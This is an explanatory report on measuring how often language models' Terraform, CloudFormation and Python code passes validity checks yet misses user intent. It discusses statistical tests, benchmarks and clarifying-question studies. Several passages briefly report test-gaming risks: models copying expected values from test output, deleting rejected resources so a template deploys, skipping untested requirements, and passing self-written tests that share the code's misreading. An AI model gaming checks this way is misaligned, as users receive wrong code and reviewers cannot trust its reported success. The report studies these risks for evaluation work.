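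The chi-squared distribution is an approximation that can be poor when there are few discordant pairs. An exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, which gives a *p*-value of 0.69 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions across 9,595 scenarios in which there was no real difference. At the usual 5% threshold, the exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, so the test is needlessly cautious and misses real differences. The approximate test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false-positive rate stayed under 5% in every scenario, and it gives a *p*-value of 0.45 for methods A and B.

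The choice of test can decide whether a result counts as significant. Fagerland and colleagues give the example of a study of 21 children in which the discordant pairs split seven to one. The approximate test gives *p* = 0.034, the mid-*p* test 0.039 and the exact test 0.070.

Discordant pairs also show changes that a difference in accuracy hides. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of repairing language models' translations of word problems into a form that a solver could run. When a model reviewed its own translations, accuracy rose by about four percentage points on average compared with no repair, but the review broke 11.8% of the translations that had been correct. A method that acted on fixed, automatic checks broke 1.3%.

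Finding no difference on the shared requests doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Restricting the comparison leaves fewer requests, and most of those are usually concordant. With five discordant pairs, the exact test gives *p* = 0.06 even if all five favour the same method. Evaluators who compare many pairs of methods also need a stricter threshold, because some differences will look significant by chance. Nekrasov and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

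The matched comparison also leaves out requests for which only the new method produces valid code, and these may be the main reason to use it. In the example, it excludes 40 of B's 80 valid programs, of which 22 are successes and 18 are false passes.

Nekrasov and colleagues compared two systems that looked up AWS documentation for GPT-4o, one of which also searched for relevant optional settings. In their data, valid code missed the user's intent more often on requests where only one system's code passed Terraform's checks. Both systems produced valid code for 342 requests. The more thorough system alone met the intent on 17 of these and the simpler one alone on 11, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.30). The more thorough system also produced valid code for 43 requests on which the simpler one failed. Subtracting its successes on the shared requests from its total shows that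 it met the intent on 24 of those 43, or 56%, compared with 76% on the shared requests. The simpler system alone produced valid code for 25 requests and met the intent on 12 of them.

McNemar's test can cover every request if invalid code is counted as a failure. Method B alone then succeeds on 26 requests (the earlier four plus the 22 new successes) and method A alone on two, which gives χ² = 20.6 and *p* < 0.00001. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the test in this way to compare results under different prompts on the same 164 Python problems.

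Medical researchers can similarly give patients who died a quality-of-life score of zero, but *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* notes that few questionnaires define a score for death. Zero is easier to justify for code because a program that Terraform rejects builds nothing, although a user may still save time by repairing it.

The test on overall success shows that B satisfies more requests, but this could be entirely due to its higher validity rate. The test on shared requests shows whether B follows intent better when both methods produce valid code.

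### Which figures to publish together

A report on one method should give *N*, *V* and *I* as counts, so that readers can calculate all four rates, and state exactly what the first gate and the intent check were. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. The method with the highest failure rate also had strong overall success in several set-ups, so a single rate isn't enough. The paper advises reading the two figures together.

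If there were several attempts per problem, the report should state whether it pooled or averaged them and how many problems had no passing attempt. The margin of error should account for this grouping, because five attempts at one problem often fail in the same way and so give less information than attempts at five different problems. To account for this, Haing and colleagues repeatedly draw random sets of whole problems and recalculate the rate for each set.

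A nine-cell table like the one for methods A and B is the most useful thing to publish when comparing two methods. It contains each method's validity and conversion rates, the discordant pairs, and the results on requests that only one method could handle. Readers can't work out the matched comparison from separate totals for each method, because those totals don't show how the results overlap.

All these counts are based on the intent check's results, which can be wrong. For example, GPT-4o's 46 false passes include request 27, which the intent check probably failed by mistake. A report should therefore also estimate how often its intent check is wrong.

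## What happened to intent when Terraform code became more valid

Most of the errors in GPT-4o's invalid Terraform code were arguments that the AWS provider doesn't support or required arguments that the model left out. The provider's documentation lists the supported and required arguments, so Nekrasov and colleagues added extracts from it to the prompt and ran the requests again. Terraform then accepted about twice as much of the code, but the share of accepted code that also passed the policy stayed close to 73%. They conclude that knowing the schema and understanding the user are separate problems, although the data support this less firmly than the steady percentage suggests.

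### Documentation as text and as a graph

The researchers collected documentation for the 199 resource types in the benchmark. In the simpler method, they cut the pages into overlapping chunks of 1,500 characters. A separate model turned each chunk and each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each request, a program then pasted the five chunks closest in meaning into GPT-4o's prompt.

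The other method stores the same information as a knowledge graph, a network that links each resource type to its arguments, nested blocks and examples. The program ran the same search but used the five chunks only to identify the relevant resource types. It then looked these up in the graph and gave GPT-4o a structured summary of each. The summary described the required arguments and blocks, gave one example, and listed the optional arguments by name and type only. The two kinds of prompt averaged nearly the same length (1,432 and 1,462 tokens, or pieces of words), so the amount of text can't explain the difference in results.

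Three later versions gave the model more information. One selected the optional settings and the example most relevant to the request. Another made the same selection using descriptions written by a language model, because the official ones are often terse. The last added other resource types that the initial resource types refer to, such as the network that a subnet belongs to.

| Documentation in the prompt | Valid | As intended | False passes | Validity rate | Conversion rate | Overall success |
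|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 124 | 46 | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Text chunks | 321 | 240 | 81 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Basic graph | 367 | 267 | 100 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Graph, relevant options | 385 | 285 | 100 | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| Graph, rewritten descriptions | 380 | 286 | 94 | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| Graph, linked resources | 367 | 276 | 91 | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

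(These percentages are out of 457 requests. The paper's error analysis counts 458, which is why the baseline's validity rate was 37.1% earlier.)

The basic graph produced 197 more valid scripts than the baseline, a net increase of 143 scripts that met the intent and 54 false passes. Validity and overall success both rose by a factor of about 2.2, so higher validity accounts for essentially all of the gain in success. Errors involving invented or outdated elements fell from 502 to 136 with text chunks and to 61 with the graph.

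GPT-4o became more than twice as likely to produce what the user wanted, but the share of requests that resulted in code that Terraform accepts but that builds the wrong thing also rose, from 10% to 22%.

### The "Correctness-Congruence Gap"

Nekrasov and colleagues call this pattern the "Correctness-Congruence Gap". Correctness means obeying the rules of the language and the provider's schema. They describe this as a closed-world problem, because the schema lists everything allowed and a program can check code against it. Congruence means fitting the user's unstated goals, circumstances and implicit best practices, which is an open-world problem because there is no complete list of what a user might need. For example, AWS can document the permitted retention times for a message queue, but it can't document how long a particular company needs to keep its messages.

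According to the paper, documentation fixes errors of correctness, and nearly all the remaining failures are of congruence. It concludes that current models can be good "coders" but are still poor "architects", and it recommends prioritizing research on architectural reasoning over further improvements in documentation retrieval.

The distinction is useful, but the experiment doesn't measure congruence as the paper defines it. The policies mostly check things that the request mentions. In both of the intent failures the paper details, the disputed word ("serverless" in one and "WebServer" in the other) was in the prompt. A model that misses a stated requirement may have misread the prompt or not known the schema, and neither is a failure of open-ended inference about the user's goals.

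The paper's table of intent errors also covers only the baseline. Ten of the 42 errors it lists involved outdated resources, a mistake that current documentation ought to prevent. The paper has no matching table for the basic graph's 100 false passes, so readers can't check whether the remaining failures really were architectural.

In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write the configuration for running three existing multi-service applications, based on their source code. All three ran, although one needed a newer version of the Rust language. The model identified the services and databases needed and the ports they used, but it consistently left out measures such as separating the services' networks and limiting outside access to the back end.

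The source code contained evidence of the ports but not of how much isolation the developers wanted. Grynets and colleagues therefore define the minimal specification as the requirements that a model cannot reliably infer. This definition is easier to apply to an individual failure than the contrast between closed and open worlds, because it depends on whether the model had access to the missing information. Three applications are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs.

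### What the flat rate hides

A constant conversion rate can hide an improvement if the newly valid requests are harder, as in the example of methods A and B. The matched comparisons in Nekrasov and colleagues' paper show that this probably happened with text chunks.

| Comparison | Both valid | Only the first as intended | Only the second as intended | Difference in conversion rate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
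| Text chunks and no documentation | 134 | 24 | 9 | +11.2 points | 0.012 |
| Basic graph and no documentation | 150 | 21 | 14 | +4.7 points | 0.272 |
| Basic graph and text chunks | 286 | 13 | 14 | −0.3 points | 0.923 |
| Graph with relevant options and basic graph | 342 | 17 | 11 | +1.8 points | 0.299 |

The paper prints the discordant counts only for the last of these comparisons. The other counts are the only whole numbers that fit both the odds ratio and the test statistic it reports, provided the statistic includes a "continuity correction", which makes the test slightly more cautious. The paper gives the usual formula for McNemar's test, which has no such correction and gives 1.29 for counts of 17 and 11, but it reports 1.08. Subtracting 0.5 from the difference between the counts before squaring it gives 1.08, and the same correction reproduces the paper's other statistics. Without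 it, the *p*-value for text chunks would be 0.009 instead of 0.012, and every result would stay on the same side of the 5% threshold.

On the 134 requests where both methods produced valid code, text chunks met the intent 15 more times than the baseline, a gain of 11 percentage points. The unmatched conversion rate rose by only two points, so the newly valid requests must have had a lower rate, which can be estimated from the published totals.

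The baseline met the intent 124 times. At most 36 of those successes were on requests where text chunks failed validation, because there were only 36 such requests. At least 88 were therefore on the shared requests, so text chunks succeeded on at least 103 of those 134 requests (77%) and at most 137 of the 187 newly valid ones (73%). By the same reasoning, the basic graph succeeded on at least 74% of the requests it shared with the baseline and at most 72% of the new ones.

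Text chunks likely improved intent, though this isn't certain. The *p*-value of 0.012 is below the Bonferroni threshold for the three comparisons among the first three methods (0.017) but above the threshold for all six matched intent comparisons in the paper (0.008).

Nekrasov and colleagues suggest that text chunks may have helped more than the graph because they happened to include examples closer to what the user wanted, whereas the basic graph gave few details about optional settings. This is plausible, but the direct comparison does not support it. On 286 shared requests, the graph alone succeeded on 13 and text chunks alone on 14. Only one method's gain over the baseline was statistically significant, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two methods.

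The non-significant results are too imprecise to establish that intent alignment plateaued. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are −3 to +12 points for the basic graph's gain over the baseline, and −1 to +5 points for the gain of the version with relevant options over the basic graph. The graph may not have improved intent alignment at all, or it may have helped about as much as text chunks did.

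Some of the numbers in the paper's text don't match its tables. Its summary of the results gives maximums of 93.4% for validity and 76.3% for conversion, but the highest values in the tables are 84.2% and 75.3%. The abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical validation, but in the table it is a conversion rate. The summary also mentions an "iterative repair mechanism" for which the paper reports no results, so the higher figures may be left over from an experiment the paper no longer includes. The table values are safer to use because the tables also show their numerators and denominators.

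### A higher conversion rate from the same model

All of these results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Jouini compared it with GPT-5.4 and also gave it more help with the same 186 tasks. In one set-up, GPT-4o worked as an agent that could look up documentation any number of times while writing. In another, it could also make up to three further attempts after seeing the errors. The table counts code as valid if it passed both `terraform validate` and `terraform plan`.

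| Model and method | Valid | As intended | False passes | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 77 | 18 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 116 | 28 | 81% |
| GPT-4o, looking up documentation | 140 | 131 | 9 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, looking up documentation and retrying | 171 | 157 | 14 | 92% |

The first two rows look much like the plateau, since the newer model wrote far more valid code but had the same conversion rate. However, when GPT-4o could look things up itself, the number of valid scripts rose by almost half and false passes halved. This is hard to reconcile with the view that better documentation cannot fix intent failures.

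Jouini's paper doesn't compare intent on shared requests, so some of the rise could be due to which requests became valid. But newly valid requests would usually lower the rate, as they seem to have done in the earlier experiment. The two studies also used different tasks and policies, so the 94% isn't directly comparable with the 73% to 75% above. The contrast between the rows in this table is better evidence.

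Few of the failures that remained after the retries required architectural reasoning. Of the 14 false passes, 11 disappeared when the model could read the policy. According to Jouini, those policies required specific resource names that the request did not include.

### When feedback gets templates to deploy

Zhang and colleagues raised validity differently, by giving the model feedback on failed attempts. When a template fails one of the three validity checks, their system, IaCGen, first gives the model only the name of the failed check. If the model keeps failing, it receives the full error message. In another version of the experiment, a cloud engineer then tells the model what to change.

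Across six models, an average of 24.6% of templates deployed on the first attempt. Automated feedback raised the average to 74.8% within 15 attempts, with individual models ranging from 55.2% for GPT-4o to 95.5% for Claude 3.5. With the engineer's help, every model got above 90% within 25 attempts, and two Claude models reached 98%. The engineer could consult the reference templates, so a user who has only the error messages shouldn't expect 98%.

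On the 51 tasks with an intent list, the best model, Claude 3.7, met the whole list 31.4% of the time, and the average was 25.2%. Templates were scored on intent whether or not they deployed, and some that met the list may have failed the first gate. The 98% and 25.2% figures therefore can't be combined to work out what share of deployable templates do what the user wants.

If templates in the sample deployed at the 74.8% average, and every template that met the intent list also deployed, the conversion rate would be 25.2/74.8, or about 34%. This is a rough upper limit, and it would be lower if more of the templates deployed.

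Even 34% is less than half the rate in the Terraform experiment. The tasks were bigger, averaging seven resources per template against four in IaC-Eval, and a template had to match the whole list to count. Nobody scored the first drafts for intent, so we can't tell how the feedback affected it. The automated feedback covered only format, schema and deployment, and one way to get a template to deploy is to delete the resource that AWS rejects.

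### Newer benchmarks and models

*SWE-InfraBench*, which Amazon researchers posted in June 2026, has the model add something to an existing project, such as a new route in a web service. The projects use the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which lets developers define infrastructure in Python and turns their code into CloudFormation templates. An edit passes the first check if it has the right format and fits into the project. Unit tests then check the resulting template. Each model had one attempt at each of the 100 tasks.

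| Model | Edit fits into the project | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 97% | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 4% |

These very low conversion rates come after a much weaker validity check than Terraform's. Depending on the model, 40% to 85% of the errors were what the paper calls syntax errors, mainly incorrect uses of the Development Kit's properties. Terraform would have caught many of these mistakes at the planning stage. Logical errors, where the code was acceptable but didn't meet the request, made up only 5% to 30%. So most of the drop from 100% to 34% probably came from code that didn't work rather than code that worked but did the wrong thing.

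A second attempt helped a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 44% when it was given basic error messages and the number of failed tests, and to 64% when it was given the full test output. The paper warns that this output often contains the exact values the tests expect, so a model can copy them without understanding what was wrong. Adding documentation had mixed effects. When models also had the full test output, documentation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's second-attempt score from 56% to 65% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 48% to 26%.

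The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on infrastructure work. *InfraBench* (2026) gave 18 combinations of model and coding tool three attempts at each of 12 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5, working in Claude Code, averaged 89.2% and completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. The older Sonnet 4.6 averaged 52.6% with the same tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash resolved 75.0% of the 136 tasks in *FDE-Bench* (2026), which involve configuring deployment environments. Seven models had an average success rate of 82.0% when repairing an existing environment but 51.3% when building one from scratch.

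Overall success has risen on both benchmarks. Their headline scores don't separate invalid work from valid work that missed the intent, so they don't show whether conversion has also risen.

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) does check validity separately from security, but it doesn't check whether the code matches the user's request. Security is relevant here because Nekrasov and colleagues count anticipating it as part of congruence. The study gave models 17 scenarios from IaC-Eval with different amounts of guidance, then ran the security scanner Trivy on the code that passed `terraform validate`.

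When the prompt didn't mention security, Claude Opus 4 passed the scan on 4 of 134 outputs. It passed on 102 when the prompt included general advice, such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and on 124 when the prompt included a detailed list of the scanner's rules. The model could write code that met the security requirements, but it seldom did so without instructions about security.

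## Requirements the user never stated

People take security and many other requirements for granted and leave them out of their requests. *DevIntent* (Haing et al., August 2026), the source of the "unique elements" request, measures how often short Python functions miss such requirements.

### Turning deleted requirements into tests

Haing and colleagues took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of short Python tasks. For each one they wrote a clear prompt that spelled out every requirement, then deleted some of the requirements to make an ambiguous prompt. A stated test checks what the ambiguous prompt still says, and up to three hidden tests check what they deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem from the ambiguous prompt. (According to the paper's main text, the models also saw the stated test, but the prompt template in its appendix doesn't include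 it.)

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4% to 68.1% | 50.0% to 76.5% |
| Problems with at least one passing solution | 47 | 46 |
| Problems with a rate of exactly 0 or 1 | 45 | 42 |

The violation rate is the share of passing solutions that fail a hidden test, averaged over problems. On nearly every problem, either all of a model's passing solutions failed a hidden test or none did. Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic rather than random.

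Their results for individual problems also show that the rate depended much more on the problem than on the model. Of the 45 problems that both models could be scored on, both had a rate of 1 on 25 and a rate of 0 on 15. Their rates differed on only four. Claude did better on all four, but an exact test on four pairs gives *p* = 0.125, so this is weak evidence that it guesses intent better.

The list problem is one of the 25. Eight solutions passed its stated test, and none of them sorted the list. In another problem, the task is to find the prime factors of a number, and the deleted requirement is also ascending order. All ten solutions met it. The usual method divides by 2 as often as possible, then by 3, and so on, so it produces the factors in ascending order even when that isn't a goal. A rate of 0 therefore doesn't show that a model accounted for what the user might want.

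### Requirements nobody could guess

One ambiguous prompt describes a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The deleted requirement is that a string with no letters should be reversed, so "1234" should become "4321". Another prompt describes a function that returns a sorted copy of a list, but the hidden test requires descending order when the first and last numbers add up to an even number. All ten solutions to each prompt failed.

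No competent programmer would reverse "1234" after reading that prompt. A model might do it if it remembered the original problem, which is public and may be in its training data, but that would be a reason to distrust its score.

The violation rate therefore mixes poor judgment with missing information, which is the main objection to it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) makes a related objection to another benchmark, whose hidden tests settle an open choice before anyone has consulted a person. This also applies to DevIntent, because its prompt requires the model to return only a function, and a model that asked about the sort order would have failed the stated test.

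Haing and colleagues acknowledge that their tests encode one annotator's reasonable interpretation of each problem, and they present the rate as "a relative diagnostic, not an absolute measure" of whether code is correct. This answers part of the objection, since an impossible problem adds the same amount to every model's rate and needn't bias a comparison between models. But the paper's headline finding, that both models violate intent more than half the time, is about the absolute rate. The paper also gives no results for the clear prompts, which would have shown how many violations disappear once the model has the information.

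### Stated, inferable and ask-only requirements

A fairer score would treat requirements differently depending on how the model could have known about them.

| Kind of requirement | Example | If the code misses it | If the model asks about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The request says "sorted" | The model failed | Needless delay |
| Inferable | The project's documentation says that list functions return sorted output | The model failed | Usually needless delay |
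| Ask-only | A string with no letters should come back reversed | The model lacked information | Success |

These labels apply to the model's judgment. A user who wanted "4321" and got "1234" still has the wrong function, so the result counts as a false pass.

The hardest distinction is between inferable and ask-only requirements. Yao and colleagues base it on how many models miss a requirement. If an auditing model can quote a clause of the prompt that states the requirement, they call it explicit. Otherwise, they count a model as missing the requirement when most of its passing solutions fail a test for it. If more than half of the models miss it, they call the requirement ambiguous and attribute the failures to the prompt. If half or fewer do, they treat it as inferable and count the failures against the models that missed it.

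This rule is crude for DevIntent, which has only two models, but its results are sensible on the clearest cases. On 13 problems, every passing solution from both models missed the same single requirement. These include the list, the string and the odd-even sort, and all three requirements would count as ambiguous under the rule.

The rule works less well for the prime factors. Both models returned them in ascending order, so the order counts as inferable under the rule, but the solutions may have produced it by accident.

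The rule can also excuse code that misses a real requirement. Yao and colleagues warn that models may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour. Models may also misread a requirement in the same way, a risk that *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) investigates. In cloud code, for example, if most models leave out encryption unless the prompt mentions it, encryption would count as ambiguous under the rule, though many cloud engineers would add it without being told.

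A better test would be to show the short request to several competent programmers who have never seen the full version, and count how many meet the requirement. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close. Two PhD students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems, then checked that the remaining text didn't determine the missing details. But the students had read the full problems first, and this kind of check is easy to get wrong.

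Fang and colleagues analyse three failures in detail. In two of them, the model's code broke a requirement that was still in the prompt, though the paper attributes both failures to ambiguity. One prompt no longer included a worked example but still specified the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text, and the code returned a longer one. The other no longer included a guarantee that a stack of cards never runs out, but it still specified that the stack starts with 100 cards, and the code started with none.

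### Scoring the questions a model asks

If a model can learn a requirement only by asking, an evaluation has to let it ask. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used GPT-4o to make three vague versions of each of 750 programming problems. One omits the goal, one omits constraints, and one replaces precise terms with loose ones, such as "sort" with "organize". A scripted user answers any question that matches a missing detail and otherwise tells the model being tested to follow standard practice.

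The main scores are the share of missing details that the agent recovers and the average turn on which it recovers them. A combined score weights each recovered detail by 1/log₂(*t* + 1), where *t* is the turn on which the agent recovers it. The weight is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

| Agent | Details recovered | Average turn | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.722 |
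| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.365 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.279 |

CodeLlama looks quick because the average covers only the details it recovered. The combined score corrects for this.

Li and colleagues tell agents to ask when something is unclear, and all 2,250 of their tasks are unclear. An agent that always asked would never be wrong to ask, so the design can't support their suggestion that the best models have largely solved the detection of ambiguity in standard tasks.

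On ClarifyCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, although tasks had an average of 1.65 missing details and that benchmark also tells models to ask about ambiguities. This is probably because its prompts read like complete problems, whereas a request to "process" a list is obviously missing something.

Real customers can leave out far more than one or two details. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test based on a four-month project in which an engineer built a system that turns questions in everyday language into database queries. From the project's records, the researchers compiled 17 facts for an agent to discover, such as the accuracy target and the data it could train on, and six decisions that the customer had left open. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer. Fifteen models each held 10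 conversations at each of three levels of vagueness, 450 in all, and ended every conversation by submitting a list of requirements.

The submitted lists correctly included 4,227 (60%) of the 7,050 facts missing from the opening requests. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7% of the missing facts with an average of 5.5 rounds of questions, and Claude Opus 5 recovered 81.1% with 9.0. GPT-5.4 Mini asked 1.7 rounds and recovered 40.6%. Asking too few questions clearly hurt, but the comparison between the two Opus models shows that extra rounds don't always help.

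Of the 4,122 facts the customer disclosed in conversation, 874 were missing or wrong in the final lists. An evaluation that scored only the questions would count those 874 as successes. The total also treats all facts as equally important. One run by Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the facts but left out the limit on response time, which the finished system had to meet.

The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which facts each list contained. A person checked 51 of those labels and agreed with 71% of them, so small differences between models in this study mean little.

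The three kinds of requirement don't cover decisions that are still open. The customer wanted 90% of responses to take less than 15 seconds, but hadn't decided when the timer should start and stop. GPT-5.6 Sol asked, learned that nobody had decided, and recorded the question as open. Some requirements don't exist until somebody asks about them, and recording one as undecided is then the right result, but the study's recovery rate doesn't count this as a success.

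### Approving or rejecting tests

Judging an example is often easier than answering a general question. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) evaluates TiCoder, a system that asks users to approve or reject tests. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group by the larger one, so a test that 40 programs pass and 60 fail scores 0.67, and a test that all of them pass or all of them fail scores 0. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with a "right" or "wrong" answer.

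For the list request, TiCoder might ask whether [3, 1, 3] should give [1, 3]. A "yes" would rule out the version that preserves the order of first appearance and keep the one that sorts, without the user having to think to ask for sorting.

On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, one such answer raised the success rate of GPT-4-32k from 67.1% to 81.6%, and five answers raised it to 83.7%. These figures are upper limits because the answers came from a reference solution instead of a real user, so they were never wrong. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 46 points for a version in which the user also corrects wrong outputs, but the gains in its table average about 33.5 points.

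Fakhoury and colleagues also tried TiCoder on 15 programmers, who had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they approved or rejected tests. When they had to write the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%.

One test concerned the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. However, Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A mistaken answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so they consider an option to skip a test essential.

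TiCoder also can't recover a requirement that none of its programs meet. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier description of the method, notes that the final list is always a subset of the original programs and may be empty. If every program returns "1234" for the string with no letters, a test on that string scores 0, so the user is unlikely to see it. DevIntent's results suggest that this is common, since a model's solutions usually all met the hidden requirements or all missed them.

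### When a question is worth asking

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with questions instead of programs. For each possible question, a model writes two plausible answers and then three programs for each answer. CONTRA runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if it concerns required behaviour, the request doesn't already answer it, and the two answers lead to different results. At least two of the three programs for each answer must agree on a result, so that a bug in one program isn't mistaken for a real choice.

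This is a good test of whether a question matters, but it leaves out the harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the model's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess does the user harm *L*, and answering a question takes effort *q*, measured on the same scale. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when *pL* > *q*. A wrong sort order in a short script may take a minute to fix, so even *p* = 0.5 may not justify an interruption. For a message queue that might delete a company's data, *p* = 0.05 could be enough to justify asking.

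Current agents don't seem to weigh the stakes in this way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions for managing software systems. The agents asked for clarification when an instruction didn't specify which item to act on, such as which branch, because they could see the options. They didn't ask more often when an action could do wider damage.

An evaluation needs some clear tasks to detect needless questions. Fang and colleagues used 80 fully specified tasks alongside the 419 from ClarifyCodeBench. With the same underlying model, the coding agent OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of the clear tasks, while Claude Code and CONTRA each did so on 5%. But Claude Code asked only 6.3% of the questions needed on the unclear tasks, compared with 20.7% for CONTRA. An evaluation should report both rates, because an agent that never asked anything would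 score perfectly on the clear tasks.

Even a question that matches the benchmark's list may be unnecessary. CONTRA raised the share of listed questions that GPT-5.5 asked from 15.1% to 36.7%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. GPT-5.5 may often have guessed correctly without asking. The benchmark counts the extra questions as successes, but they would have delayed a user in a hurry.

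When a wrong guess is easy to undo, the model can make a choice and tell the user what it chose. A CONTRA plug-in for Claude Code lists such choices after the work is finished. On 40 tasks from real Python projects, it raised from 2.9% to 46.3% the share of reported decisions that explained what the request left open, what the agent chose and what the alternative was. A user who reads "I kept the order of first appearance, but I can sort the list instead" can correct a wrong guess in a few words.

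## Tests that repeat the code's own misreading

Coding agents often treat a task as finished once the code passes tests they wrote themselves. These tests can catch crashes and slips, but they are much worse at catching a misread request, because the model may repeat the misreading when it writes the tests.

Suppose a user asks a model to remove duplicates from a list and wants one copy of each value, but the model takes this to mean keeping only the values that occur once. It writes a function to do this and a test that expects [2] from the list [1, 1, 2]. The first draft crashes because of a typo, so the test fails. Fixing the typo raises the pass rate from 0% to 100%, but the function returns [2] where the user wanted [1, 2].

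The failed test gave the model information about its code but none about the user. A failure shows that the code and the test disagree. If both follow from the same misreading, revising them until they agree can't expose it. Liu and colleagues, whose data-processing programs all failed the intent check, use the term "interpretive lock-in" for the same mistake surviving revision of the plan, code and tests. The term describes a pattern in those files, not what happens inside the model.

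### Thirty database queries

Their October 2026 study used TPC-DS, a standard database benchmark with a retailer's sales tables and a set of SQL queries. The researchers rewrote 30 of the queries as requests in ordinary language. For each request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan, a program using PySpark (a Python tool for processing large tables) and a set of tests. The model never saw the SQL or its output, which served as the intent check.

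In the first of three pipelines, the model wrote everything once. In the second, it saw the test failures and could revise the program up to twice, but could make only small repairs to the tests, such as fixing imports or sample data. The third added an audit, in which the model listed the requirements in the request, looked for them in the plan, program and tests, and could then revise all three.

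| | One pass | Test-guided revision | Audit-guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls allowed | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Programs that ran on the full database | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Programs that passed their own tests | 22 | 29 | 30 |
| Outputs that matched the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of requirements the program met | 76.7% | 79.1% | 81.0% |
| Average test coverage of requirements | 81.3% | 84.8% | 87.7% |

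The last two rows refer to 334 requirements that the researchers drew from the SQL, the requests and the output formats. Test-guided revision helped seven more programs pass their tests, but for only one task did it raise the share of requirements met, and the original program for that task had crashed. The audit raised that share for three tasks and improved test coverage for 11. One audited program passed all its own tests and then failed to run on the full database.

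A score of zero could mean that the comparison was broken. Liu and colleagues tested the comparison on 57 cases with known answers, and it got all of them right. It accepted 33 unaltered reference outputs and three with reordered rows. It rejected 21 with a deliberate change, such as a renamed column, a missing row or an altered number.

They also reran the original SQL, which reproduced 28 of the 30 references. The other two had come from special code that is no longer available, and for one of them the SQL returned 2,513 rows instead of the stored 53. Excluding those two tasks, 77 programs across the three pipelines passed their own tests, and none matched its reference. But rerunning the SQL can't reveal an error in the SQL itself or in its translation into a request.

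### How the defects got past the tests

For each requirement that a program broke despite passing its tests, Liu and colleagues asked why no test had failed.

| Why no test failed | One pass | Audit-guided revision |
|---|---|---|
| The plan included the requirement, but no test checked it | 13 | 17 |
| The plan and the tests both left it out | 6 | 7 |
| A test checked only part of it | 10 | 13 |
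| A test took the program's own output format as correct | 9 | 11 |
| The test data gave the same result either way | 0 | 3 |
| A test repeated the program's wrong logic | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **39** | **52** |

No test covered the requirement in 19 of the 39 cases and 24 of the 52 in the audit. In the rest, a test covered it and passed anyway. More of the audited programs passed their tests and were counted, so the larger audit total doesn't mean that revision added defects. Both columns average about 1.7 or 1.8 defects per passing program.

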